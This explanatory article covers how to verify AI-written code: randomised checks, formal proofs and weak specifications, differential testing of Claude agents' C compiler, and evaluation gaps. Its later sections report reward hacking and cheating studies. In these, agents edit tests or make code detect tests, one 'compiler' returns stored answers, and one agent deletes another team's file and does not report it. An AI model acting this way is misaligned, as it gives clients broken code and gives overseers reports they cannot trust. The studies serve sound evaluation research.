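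In Freivalds' test, the odds of catching a wrong C depend only on the verifier's random choices. The bound holds even if the producer tries to cheat, provided that it has to commit to C before the verifier draws r. If the verifier always used (1, 0), the wrong C above would pass every time. Random testing of a program on ordinary inputs gives no comparable bound, because nobody knows what share of the inputs would trigger a fault.

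On real hardware, floating-point rounding makes A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when C is right, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. In experiments for *Kernel Contracts*, the test missed every error of half the tolerance threshold and caught every error of 1.5 times the threshold. Whether the test saves time depends on the size of the matrices. On an Nvidia H100, ten rounds took 0.48% as long as the multiplication itself for matrices with 32,768 rows. For matrices with 1,024 rows, they took 185% as long, so it would have been quicker to multiply again.

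### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof can cover all the inputs that testing leaves out. The programmer states the contract in logic, usually as a *precondition*, which the inputs must meet, and a *postcondition*, which the result must meet. For the invoice function, the postcondition would be the client's rounding rule. If a proof checker accepts the proof, the rule holds for every invoice that meets the precondition.

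Tools reach that verdict in different ways. Lean has a small core program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Dafny turns the code and its contract into formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Neither tool's result depends on whether an AI or a person wrote the code or the proof.

Three things still require trust. The first is the checker, which can be bypassed. Dafny has an attribute that makes it accept a statement without proof, and Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. Anyone who receives verified code has to check that it uses neither.

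The contract also needs checking, because the proof shows only that the code meets it. The contract may define correct behaviour as matching another program. For example, *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2025) describes a tool that proves an optimised kernel is equivalent to the original, so any fault in the original carries over.

Finally, a proof depends on its model of the environment, which is everything it assumes about outside code and hardware. One issue in *SWE-Proof*, the collection of 500 real software issues with formal specifications, involves a bug in the plotting library matplotlib that cut off parts of some histograms. The formal specification requires each side of the plot's bounding box to touch the outermost point. The proof relies on an *axiom*, an unproved assumption, that an existing library function returns all the points in order. If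 the axiom were false, the plot could still be cut off even though the proof was valid. The researchers tested such axioms by running the real functions on many inputs, which provides good evidence but not proof.

A second gap in the same project is that the verified program and the software people run are in different languages, for example Lean and Python. To compare the two, the researchers had a model translate the Lean program into Python, then ran the translation and the repaired library function on at least 100,000 generated inputs. They consider the translation the weakest part of the guarantee.

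### AI-written code with proofs

Proving real software correct used to take experts a long time. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* mentions a 1,000-line compiler optimisation whose proof took a 10,000-line script and more than a year of an expert's work. Language models have reduced that time. In the *SWE-Proof* experiments, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a specification for each issue, code that met it, and a matching fix for the real software. Counting only the fixes whose code also passed verification changed the success rate by at most 1.6 percentage points.

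The specification was the harder part. Without any formal tools, the agent fixed 85.0% of the issues, as judged by tests it never saw. Writing its own specification first made almost no difference, with results between 83.8% and 85.6% depending on the verification tool. Given a correct specification, it fixed between 94.0% and 96.2%. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but that information alone raised the rate only to 88.2%. The model that wrote the supplied specifications had an advantage over the agent because it had seen the accepted fix and its tests.

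These results also change how to interpret the 0.1-point drop in success mentioned earlier for agents that wrote formal logic. Their code had to verify against their own specification, whereas a fix from an agent that wrote prose failed if a search found an input on which it behaved differently from the accepted fix. The small drop therefore shows that agents can satisfy the contracts they write, but it is little evidence of whether those contracts are right.

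Verified code can still fail tests. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes specifications and code in Dafny, proves that the code meets them and translates it into Rust. On two sets of programming problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed hidden tests. The failures could come from inadequate specifications, errors in the translation or faulty tests, and the experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

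Some proof tools, such as the C verifier VeriFast, are also still difficult for models because they need a precise description of how each function uses memory. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested models on writing such specifications for 303 functions. The models mostly preserved the functions' behaviour, but verification had only a modest success rate, and the recurring errors concerned memory. The best model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have long since overtaken.

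### When the contract is too weak

"The output is sorted" is too weak a contract for a sorting program because an empty list satisfies it. If the output must also have the same length as the input, a program can still return 0, 0, 0 for any three numbers. If the output must instead contain the same distinct values as the input, the program can drop duplicates and return 1, 2 for the input 2, 1, 2. Even both requirements together allow 1, 1, 2 for that input. The contract must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with every item appearing as often as before. The instructions that Maaz and colleagues gave their agent include the distinct-values requirement as an example of a useful property. It is useful because a violation would reveal a real bug, but it does not define sorting.

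Some contracts don't specify anything about the result. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published method for writing Python code by way of Dafny, again with Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved only properties such as that they would terminate and never read past the end of an array. The method's example prompt had no postcondition either, and the model followed it. Most of the code was in fact right, but the evidence for that is the benchmark's basic tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed, rather than Dafny's acceptance.

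A contract can look substantial and still be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition refers to a rule named "MaxCorrect", which only requires the result to be at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes verification.

On larger tasks, contracts usually fall short by covering only part of the job. When agents in the *SWE-Proof* project wrote specifications from the issue alone, only 56% passed an audit by a panel of models. The most common problem, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification left out some of the functions the fix had to change. Its descriptions of the other functions were usually correct. Even when the agent's fix succeeded, the specification failed the audit about half the time, compared with 92% of the time when the fix failed.

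The best defence is to test the contract on something known to be wrong. *SWE-Proof* requires that the original buggy code fail verification, then checks that slightly altered versions of the correct code fail too. *Kernel Contracts* calls for three programs with each contract: one that fails everything, one that passes ordinary tests but breaks the contract, and one that is correct. If the check cannot separate the last two, the contract needs rewriting. Vempaty and colleagues examined the contracts of 1,316 Rust programs that had passed both verification and hidden tests, in part by trying the postconditions on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 of the programs (40.7%) had contracts that passed.

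### When the contract is silent on the disputed point

The contract in the earlier invoice example gives the tax rate but not when to round, so it allows both 3.47 and 3.48. A check that follows the contract will accept both values and can't show which is right. If a check accepts only one, whoever wrote it chose a rounding rule that the contract doesn't specify, and the check may reject correct code.

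The NaN results in Shah and Shrestha's audit concern behavior left unspecified in this way. Many of the kernels returned an ordinary number where the reference program returned NaN, and their authors may never have meant to support such inputs. Shah and Shrestha count this as a violation because each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a particular module in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, and so should do whatever that module does. This reading is reasonable, and NaN often warns that a calculation has gone wrong, but someone who passes in only ordinary numbers would not notice the difference. *Kernel Contracts* avoids the argument by requiring each kernel to declare whether it passes NaN on, masks it in a documented way or raises an error, so a kernel that silently replaces NaN breaks the contract.

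A formal contract can be perfectly precise and still not cover the disputed case. If a model fills that gap without comment, the contract will look complete.

### When a model mistranslates the contract

A requirement that is clear in English can also be mistranslated into logic. One HumanEval problem asks for the largest position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had a model translate this into logic 30 times. Five translations were correct. Eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position exists. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 the right answer is 1, counting positions from 0, but the mistaken contract also accepts −1, so a faulty program that never checks position 1 and returns −1 passes.

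Choosing the most common translation would select the mistaken version here, because repeated attempts by one model tend to go wrong in the same way. Dai and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having the model express the requirement in two different formal languages. They accepted a translation only if a solver could prove it equivalent to a version in the other language.

For each problem, a program created the two languages from ten of the model's draft translations, rather than using established languages such as Lean and Dafny. It cut the drafts into fragments and turned the fragments into building blocks for each language. Both languages could express every draft, but the resulting formulas had different structures, so the model could not reuse the structure of one formula when writing the other.

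Dai and colleagues measured shared error by counting how often pairs of wrong translations were logically equivalent, meaning that both contained the same mistake. The table gives the averages over three model settings.

| Problems | Both translations in the same standard language | One translation in each of the two new languages |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25.23% | 21.88% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.07% | 5.72% |

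Changing the language therefore reduced shared error by about an eighth on HumanEval+ and by more than two fifths on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems. More than a fifth of the wrong pairs on HumanEval+ still agreed. The versions in both new languages came from the same drafts, so a misreading of the requirement found in most of the drafts could survive in both.

The method accepted a translation for 30% of the HumanEval+ problems and 9% of the LiveCodeBench problems, while choosing the most common translation did so for 73% and 49%. Only 39% and 13% of the problems had even one correct translation among the initial drafts, so the simpler method must often have accepted wrong ones. Even when the two languages agreed, only 44% to 69% of the accepted translations were fully correct, depending on the model and the problems, meaning that they accepted every right output tried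 and rejected every faulty program. The experiment used small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, and stronger ones may translate better.

Disagreement between the languages also exposed a gap in a requirement. Another HumanEval problem asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but does not specify the answer when the first word is empty. In the standard language, 13 of 22 valid translations required true for an empty word and only 2 required false, so the point looked nearly settled. In one of the new languages, 8 of 10 translations required false, while in the other all 10 required true. The model was consistent within each language but not between them, and only the requirement's author could decide which answer was right.

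## Checking code against an existing program or recorded data

An existing program can help with cases that a written contract doesn't cover, because it still returns an answer for them. If a client has used the same accounting package for years, the package's total for a disputed invoice is good evidence of what the client expects. A tester can run the same invoices through both the package and the agent's new function, then look for differences. Testers call this *differential testing*, and the program that supplies the expected answers is the *reference implementation*.

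In 1981, Davis and Weyuker proposed checking a program that has no other oracle by comparing it with a second program written independently from the same specification. They called the second program a *pseudo-oracle*.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes several years of using the method at the computer maker Digital, mainly on C compilers, which translate C code into instructions a processor can run. Comparison is easy to arrange because C has several compilers and any C program can serve as a test input.

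### The steps of a differential test

A differential test has six steps: choose inputs, run both programs, normalise the outputs, compare them, shrink any input that causes a disagreement, and decide which program is wrong.

Good inputs exercise code deep in the program. A compiler rejects random text almost at once, so most of its code never runs. McKeeman's team generated test programs at seven levels of quality, starting with random characters. Programs at higher levels followed the grammar and type rules of C, then also avoided operations with no defined result, and finally resembled programs that people write.

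Both programs have to run under the same conditions, because a difference in settings would look like a fault in the code. For the invoice function, the tax rate, date and currency settings must match.

Normalising removes differences that don't matter. For example, the old package might print "EUR 3,47" where the new function returns 3.47. McKeeman's team printed only a few digits of each floating-point number because they weren't interested in rounding differences. Doing the same with invoices would hide the fault the client cares about, since 3.47 and 3.48 both become 3.50 when rounded to the nearest ten cents.

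A computer can then compare the outputs millions of times at little cost. An input that causes a disagreement is often too long for anyone to see why, so a tool simplifies it piece by piece, keeping each change that preserves the disagreement. A 40-line invoice might shrink to the two 0.05-euro lines in the earlier example. McKeeman's tool tried 23 kinds of change, such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1. It typically reduced programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

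A mismatch does not show which program is wrong. With three or more programs, a tester can take a majority vote; otherwise someone has to consult the specification or the client. The reference is wrong surprisingly often. Most of the bugs that McKeeman's team found were in the compilers they used for comparison. *Practical Testing of a C99 Compiler Using Output Comparison* (2022) reports that tests of a new compiler for Palm handheld computers also exposed eighteen bugs in GCC, a long-established and widely used C compiler.

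The best-known tool for such tests is Csmith, which generates random C programs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of using it, during which the team reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program, even though the major ones had already passed large fixed test suites.

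### Earlier versions, saved outputs and recorded traffic

The reference can be an earlier version of the same program. McKeeman recommends this when a new compiler has to reproduce the behaviour of an old one, and notes that the comparison flags every changed result, including corrections. The method also suits *ports*, which are versions of a program rewritten in another programming language. Examples include the AI-written ports of Bun and of parts of the Ladybird browser.

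Saved outputs can replace an old version that no longer runs. McKeeman's colleagues also saved the results of new random tests without first checking that they were right. If a later version of the compiler gave a different result, either the old result or the new one was wrong, and a developer could investigate. McKeeman argues that a wrong recording does no harm, since the compiler is no worse than before. Unchecked recordings are less safe with a coding agent, because an agent told to make every test pass may change correct code to match a wrong recording.

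When a program is already in use, an engineer can record the requests that reach it, send copies to the new version and compare the two versions' answers. The new version has to run in isolation, or it might repeat actions such as emailing invoices to customers. Recorded requests include combinations that testers are unlikely to think of, in roughly the proportions that occur in real use.

Google does something similar with XLA, the compiler that prepares machine-learning programs for its TPU chips. Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026), in *XLA from the Trenches*, report that XLA's ordinary test suite runs well over a million tests per pass, yet errors that silently corrupt results still get through. Google already searched daily for the fastest compiler settings, using operations from real workloads. The team added a check that the output under each candidate setting matches the default setting's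 output within a small tolerance. The check would miss a fault that affects both settings equally, but other tests compare the chip's results with those of a slower reference program.

These comparisons, together with AI agents that write new tests and draft fixes, have helped repair more than 142 bugs. In one case, a program that wrote to position 5 of a list also overwrote position 261, because the compiler had numbered the positions with 8-bit integers, which repeat every 256. In another, the daily check flagged a fault, but nobody fixed it before it caused a hundredfold drop in a customer's evaluation results a few days later.

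Cano and colleagues found they needed both real and generated inputs. Generated programs are good at reaching unusual cases in new parts of the compiler, but much of the testing time can go to code that real workloads rarely use.

### How Claude agents used GCC to build a C compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini had asked 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch, in Rust, that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. They had no internet access. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the tools around the agents.

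At first the agents worked from existing compiler test suites, and each claimed a different failing test by adding a small file to the shared code repository. When the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent moved on to compiling a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite. The kernel was harder to divide among the agents because it either worked or did not. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

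Carlini solved this by treating GCC as a compiler known to be good:

1. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled.
3. If the kernel failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the location of the bug.

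If Claude's compiler mishandles exactly one of 2,844 files and each trial halves the number of suspect files, 12 trials are enough to find it. Because each agent started with a different random selection, the agents found different mishandled files and could work in parallel. Later they also had to search for pairs of files that worked when Claude's compiler handled only one of them but failed when it handled both.

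Carlini could presume that the parts of the kernel compiled by GCC were correct. The procedure tested whether the whole kernel worked, rather than comparing two outputs as an ordinary differential test does, so it could locate only bugs that visibly broke the kernel.

The finished compiler could build a version of Linux that started on three families of processor. It also compiled large programs such as PostgreSQL and FFmpeg, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including one of GCC's own. But it could not build every project, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations were all off. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a runnable program, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that already worked.

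### What outsiders found in the compiler

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He considers it a competent textbook implementation but writes that several design choices "suggest optimization toward passing tests". His main example concerns *system headers*, the files that describe the operating system's standard functions to a C program. The compiler appeared to use built-in versions of the parts its tests needed instead of reading these files. Lattner concludes that it would not generalise well beyond its test suite.

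An early bug report fits this diagnosis. According to harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), users found within hours of the release that the example program in the compiler's instructions did not compile on fresh installations of two common Linux systems. The compiler was looking for two standard headers in the wrong place.

Results from random tests were more mixed. Users who tried Csmith found that the compiler produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs. It also did so for 5 of 101 programs from YARPGen, a generator that works out the correct output of each program it creates. Regehr (2026), whose research group made both tools, then ran YARPGen himself, shrank each failing program to a few lines and asked OpenAI's agent Codex to fix the bug. In one bug, the compiler simplified a condition by assuming that converting a number to a smaller type never changes its value, but 256 becomes 0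 when stored in 8 bits.

After 11 fixes, the compiler miscompiled none of about 200,000 new programs from YARPGen and about 200,000 from Csmith. Regehr notes that the compiler could easily have been so specialised for its original tests that no small set of changes would have made it work more generally. It was not that specialised for the part of C that these tools generate, so Lattner's criticism seems to apply more to some parts of the compiler than to others. Regehr has no doubt that more miscompilation bugs remain outside that part of the language.

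### What a run without failures shows

A clean run on random inputs puts a limit on how often the program fails. Suppose it fails on a share q of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n of those inputs at random. All n will pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

| Random inputs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
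|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

If a program failed on 1.5% of inputs, 200 random tests would all pass only about 5% of the time. Passing all 200 therefore gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, and the true rate may be zero. Even a very low bound may be too high for a busy service. At one million invoices a day, a failure rate of 0.0003% would mean three wrong invoices daily.

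*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions behind this calculation. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in use, the runs must be independent, the check must detect every failure, and no failure may occur. A differential test detects only disagreements with the reference, so the bound applies to how often the two programs visibly differ and does not cover errors they share.

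The bound can rise sharply if the first condition fails. In an example by Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of input, which gives a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. Only 6 of the tests cover one of the classes. If that class makes up about 10% of real use, the bound rises to about 4%, because six passed tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% within the class, and a tenth of that is about 4%. Adding 300 tests of that class would bring the bound down to about 0.2%.

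The formula doesn't apply to a hand-made test suite, because the suite's author chose the cases instead of drawing them at random from real use. Suppose an agent writes 200 invoice tests and every invoice has a single line. Rounding per line and rounding once give the same total on such invoices, so all 200 tests would pass even if the function got every longer invoice wrong. Repetition causes a similar problem in recorded traffic, where 200 copies of one customer's monthly subscription invoice test little more than one copy would.

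Fixing a bug and restarting the test also changes how many tests are needed. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The requirement was 99% confidence that the software would fail less than once in 1,000 demands, which by their calculation takes 4,602 tests without a failure. If developers fix the software after each failure and restart the same test, it will eventually pass by luck, whatever its true failure rate. Littlewood and Wright therefore include earlier failures in the calculation. After a failure on the 1,000th test, they would require 5,635 further tests without a failure.

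Even this stricter rule doesn't account for a fix that introduces a serious new fault, which is a concern with coding agents, as the late stages of Carlini's project show. At a minimum, the tester needs fresh random inputs after each fix, because the agent may have fixed only the cases it saw.

### Inputs that nobody tried

A random generator covers only the kinds of program it was written to generate. The 2011 version of Csmith produced no strings, floating-point numbers or recursive functions. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that when Csmith had almost stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other techniques still found many. Csmith had run out of bugs that the kind of program it generates could trigger.

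Claude's compiler had a large gap of this sort. A C compiler must reject certain invalid programs, but Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that Claude's compiler accepted many of them, including programs that do arithmetic on whole data structures or declare the same variable twice in the same scope. Compiling the Linux kernel or a Csmith program cannot reveal this, because those programs are valid. Shape of Code suggests that the model's training data had the same gap, since published source code mostly compiles. A tester could add an existing free collection of tests for these rules to the suite.

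### Behaviour that the reference leaves open

Two correct programs can give different answers if the specification allows more than one. The C standard, for example, does not fix the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. It also lists *undefined behaviours*, such as exceeding the largest value of a signed integer, after which the program may do anything. For a disagreement between compilers to be evidence of a bug, Csmith's programs must avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and must not depend on any of 52 further choices that the standard leaves to the compiler.

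Shrinking a program can reintroduce undefined behaviour. This happened with one of Regehr's programs, and Codex's attempt to make the compiler handle it "correctly" went badly wrong. Regehr noticed and discarded the change, but an agent working alone might have kept it.

In Google's early tests of XLA, most disagreements were false alarms. Some came from invalid inputs, such as negative numbers in an operation that takes square roots, and others from harmless rounding differences. Cano and colleagues write that even a 5% false-positive rate is "fatal to developer adoption", because engineers who spend hours on a false alarm start to ignore the reports. The team put as much work into removing false alarms as into generating tests. It restricted inputs to valid ranges and made the reference program imitate the chip's approximations.

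Where the specification leaves a case open, the client has to decide whether the old program's behaviour is a requirement. If the accounting package lists invoices with the same date in the order they were entered, customers may rely on that order, or nobody may have noticed it.

### Errors that both programs share

Comparing two programs cannot reveal a *common-mode failure*, in which both go wrong in the same way on the same input. *The problem with differential testing* (Cuoq, 2013) gives an example. Cuoq wrote a program to find multiplications whose result changes when the computer rounds it twice instead of once. Examples should have been easy to find, but the program printed none, whether Cuoq compiled it with GCC or Clang. Both compilers had replaced the test with a comparison of a number with itself. Both also appeared to use LLVM to generate the final instructions, so a single bug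 may have caused both errors.

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers return the same wrong result for a Csmith program, though they acknowledge that they would not notice if every compiler did. Their programs contained no floating-point arithmetic, so they could not have found Cuoq's case. Their experience is good evidence that separately developed compilers rarely share bugs, but it doesn't extend to programs with a common origin, such as several versions written by one model.

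The reference may also contain an old error that the new program corrects. If the client's package rounds each line but the client has now decided to round only once, a correct function will disagree with the package on many invoices. The tester then needs a list of intended changes to avoid repeated false rejects.

### Recordings that are out of date or one-sided

Recorded data can go out of date. If the tax rate was 9% last year, the recorded total for the three lines of 1.05 euros would be 3.43, and a function that correctly applies this year's 10% would fail the check. Re-recording every output from the new program would also save any new bugs, so it is safer to rerun the old version with the new rate or have a person confirm each changed total.

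Recordings also contain only what particular users did during a particular period. A month of invoices may contain no refunds, and customers may have learned to avoid a feature that crashed in the old version. The new version might handle refunds wrongly, and no recorded case would expose the error. Bishop and Povyakalo's remedy of adding tests for rare classes works here too, but someone first has to know which classes are missing.

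### What the outputs do not show

Two programs can agree on every output and still differ in ways that matter to their users. The harshanu.space test compiled SQLite with Claude's compiler and with GCC, then ran the same 42 database operations on both builds. All the results matched, but the GCC build, with optimisation off, took 10.3 seconds, while the build from Claude's compiler took 2 hours 6 minutes, about 737 times as long. Almost all of the extra time went into one query, which ran 158,129 times slower. Inserting 100,000 rows took only 1.7 times as long, so a benchmark without that query would have shown a much smaller slowdown.

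The compiler also produced the same file whether or not it was asked to optimise. Shape of Code found that the compiler contained code for removing repeated calculations, but in a few trial programs it did not remove them. Comparing results cannot detect this, because the repeated calculations give the right answer.

A tester can add speed and memory use to the comparison by measuring both programs and setting a limit. Security and maintainability are harder to cover. An invoice service could return the right total every time and still let one customer open another's invoices, and nobody would notice unless a test tried it. Shape of Code called the compiler's code surprisingly well organised, while Carlini rated it reasonable but nowhere near the work of an expert Rust programmer.

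### A reference that the producer can call or copy

A new program can match the reference program's output by calling it. Claude's compiler calls GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because the code it generates itself is more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Carlini disclosed this, but a working kernel alone would not have revealed it. An invoice function could also send every invoice to the old accounting package and return the result, which would work until the client switched the package off. Running the new program on a machine without the reference program exposes this kind of dependency.

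Copying is harder to detect. Lattner writes that the code of GCC and LLVM was clearly in the model's training data, and that Claude effectively translated large parts of it into Rust. Shape of Code reports that a search for some of the compiler's comments found no matches elsewhere, but a translation may not keep comments. Copying may be acceptable if the client wants the same behaviour, but the comparison will not reveal any copied errors. A tester can check for copying by running the new program on inputs that trigger a known bug in the reference. If the new program makes the same mistake, its agreement with the reference on other inputs is weaker evidence that both are right.

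## How a producer can satisfy a check without being correct

An invoice function that forwards every invoice to the old accounting package passes a comparison with that package without calculating anything. Ordinary tests leave room for similar results. A test suite is a finite list of inputs and expected outputs, and many programs can return those outputs while breaking the specification on other inputs. Sion and April describe three ways in which a producer can end up with a passing suite that is poor evidence. For the client who wants the tax rounded once per invoice, they look like this:

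- *Fitting the tests.* The producer can see a test that expects 3.47 euros for three lines of 1.05. It changes the code until that test passes, but the function still gets other invoices wrong.
- *A shared misreading.* The producer believes that the client wants the tax rounded on every line. The function returns 3.48, and the producer's own test expects 3.48.
- *Thin tests.* The producer rounds correctly, but every invoice in its tests has a single line. Months later another agent rewrites the function to round on every line, and all the tests still pass.

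### The evaluation gap

Researchers can measure how far visible tests overstate the quality of a program by keeping other tests back. The visible suite is open to the producer while it works. The hidden suite comes from the same specification, and the producer never sees it. Sion and April define the *evaluation gap* as

Δ = Pr[the program passes every visible test] − Pr[the program passes every hidden test].

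If an agent writes 100 programs, and 95 pass all the visible tests but 70 pass all the hidden ones, the gap is 25 percentage points.

Fitting a program to the visible tests widens the gap between its pass rates on the visible and hidden tests. A misreading shared by the code and the visible tests widens the gap only if whoever wrote the hidden tests read the specification correctly. If the code is correct, thin tests from the producer do not affect the gap, because the code passes both suites. The gap describes the program, so judging the tests requires another method, mutation testing, described at the end of this section.

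### Visible and hidden scores on large programs

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task had a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, most of which checked one feature each. An average of 93 hidden tests per task checked the same features in combination. In the database task, for example, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, so a program that follows it should pass both suites.

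Zhao and colleagues calculate each program's gap as the share of visible tests it passed minus the share of hidden tests it passed. The table shows four of their cases.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C "compiler" that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Earlier, genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
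| Carlini's C compiler, written by Claude agents | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The first "compiler" recognised the visible test programs and returned their known results. The agent had already produced a real compiler, but the controlling program kept whichever candidate scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real one.

Such deliberate exploits were rare, and the database is a more typical case. Each of its routines worked alone, but they shared no record of which columns a query had created, so queries that combined features failed. The client could not have detected this from the visible test scores, which were close to perfect for nearly every agent.

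The gap grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. More capable models had smaller gaps, but even the best of those tested, which date from early 2026 or earlier, had some gap.

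Giving an agent more attempts did not reliably help. In an earlier experiment that Zhao and colleagues report alongside their main one, models tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels. The visible score measured the kernel's speed alone, and the hidden score measured the speed of training a whole neural network with it. The gap between apparent and real success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds of optimisation to 57.8 after 100. The researchers also had the models review their own history for signs that they were exploiting the measurement. The best setting cut the share of false improvements from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

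Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap". *Reward hacking* means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. A gap doesn't by itself establish reward hacking, because the hidden tests are also harder. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. If the agents had failed only because the visible tests covered too little, the added tests should have helped more consistently. Some of these programs were probably just hard to write.

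Carlini's compiler supports the same reading. Nobody had developed it against these visible tests, yet it had a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from its failure to reject invalid C programs, a weakness that Shape of Code also found. The hidden suite had 61 tests of this kind, while the suite used to develop the compiler had none. A gap is therefore good evidence that the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but someone has to read the code to find out why.

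### Tests that contradict the specification

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and had a model alter the tests so that they conflicted with the written description. One version had a single wrong expected value, and the other had two tests that required different results for the same input. The instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. An agent that obeyed would pass none of the tasks, however easy or hard they were, so any agent that passed one had taken a shortcut.

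GPT-5 passed 76% of the 349 tasks from real software projects when each contained one wrong value, but only 2.9% of the 103 short contest problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the software tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that behaved differently when a test was running.

Zhong and colleagues count all these passes as cheating, but the reason for a pass was not always clear. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting that the task had told it to replace, and said that this preserved compatibility with older code. The researchers could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task, but either way the client gets code that breaks the specification.

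The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often GPT-5 cheated. On contest problems with contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On the software tasks, it still cheated 54% of the time under the strict prompt. A producer that cannot report an impossible task can only fail or find a way around the test. When GPT-5 could also end the task by flagging it for a person, its cheating rate fell to 9%. The same option cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12% but made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

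### How often current models cheat

Those models are now more than a year old, but in December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for current ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

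The scenarios cover agents' work in general, not only programming. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

Gray Swan warns that even a low rate of cheating adds up, because agents have many chances to cheat each day. If an agent had 100 chances a day and an independent 0.8% probability of cheating on each, it would cheat at least once on about 55% of days.

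CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives quite different figures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini reached 75% and Grok 78%. These rates depend heavily on which temptations the testers set up. They are useful for comparing models on the same test, but they do not give the probability that a particular piece of code is faulty.

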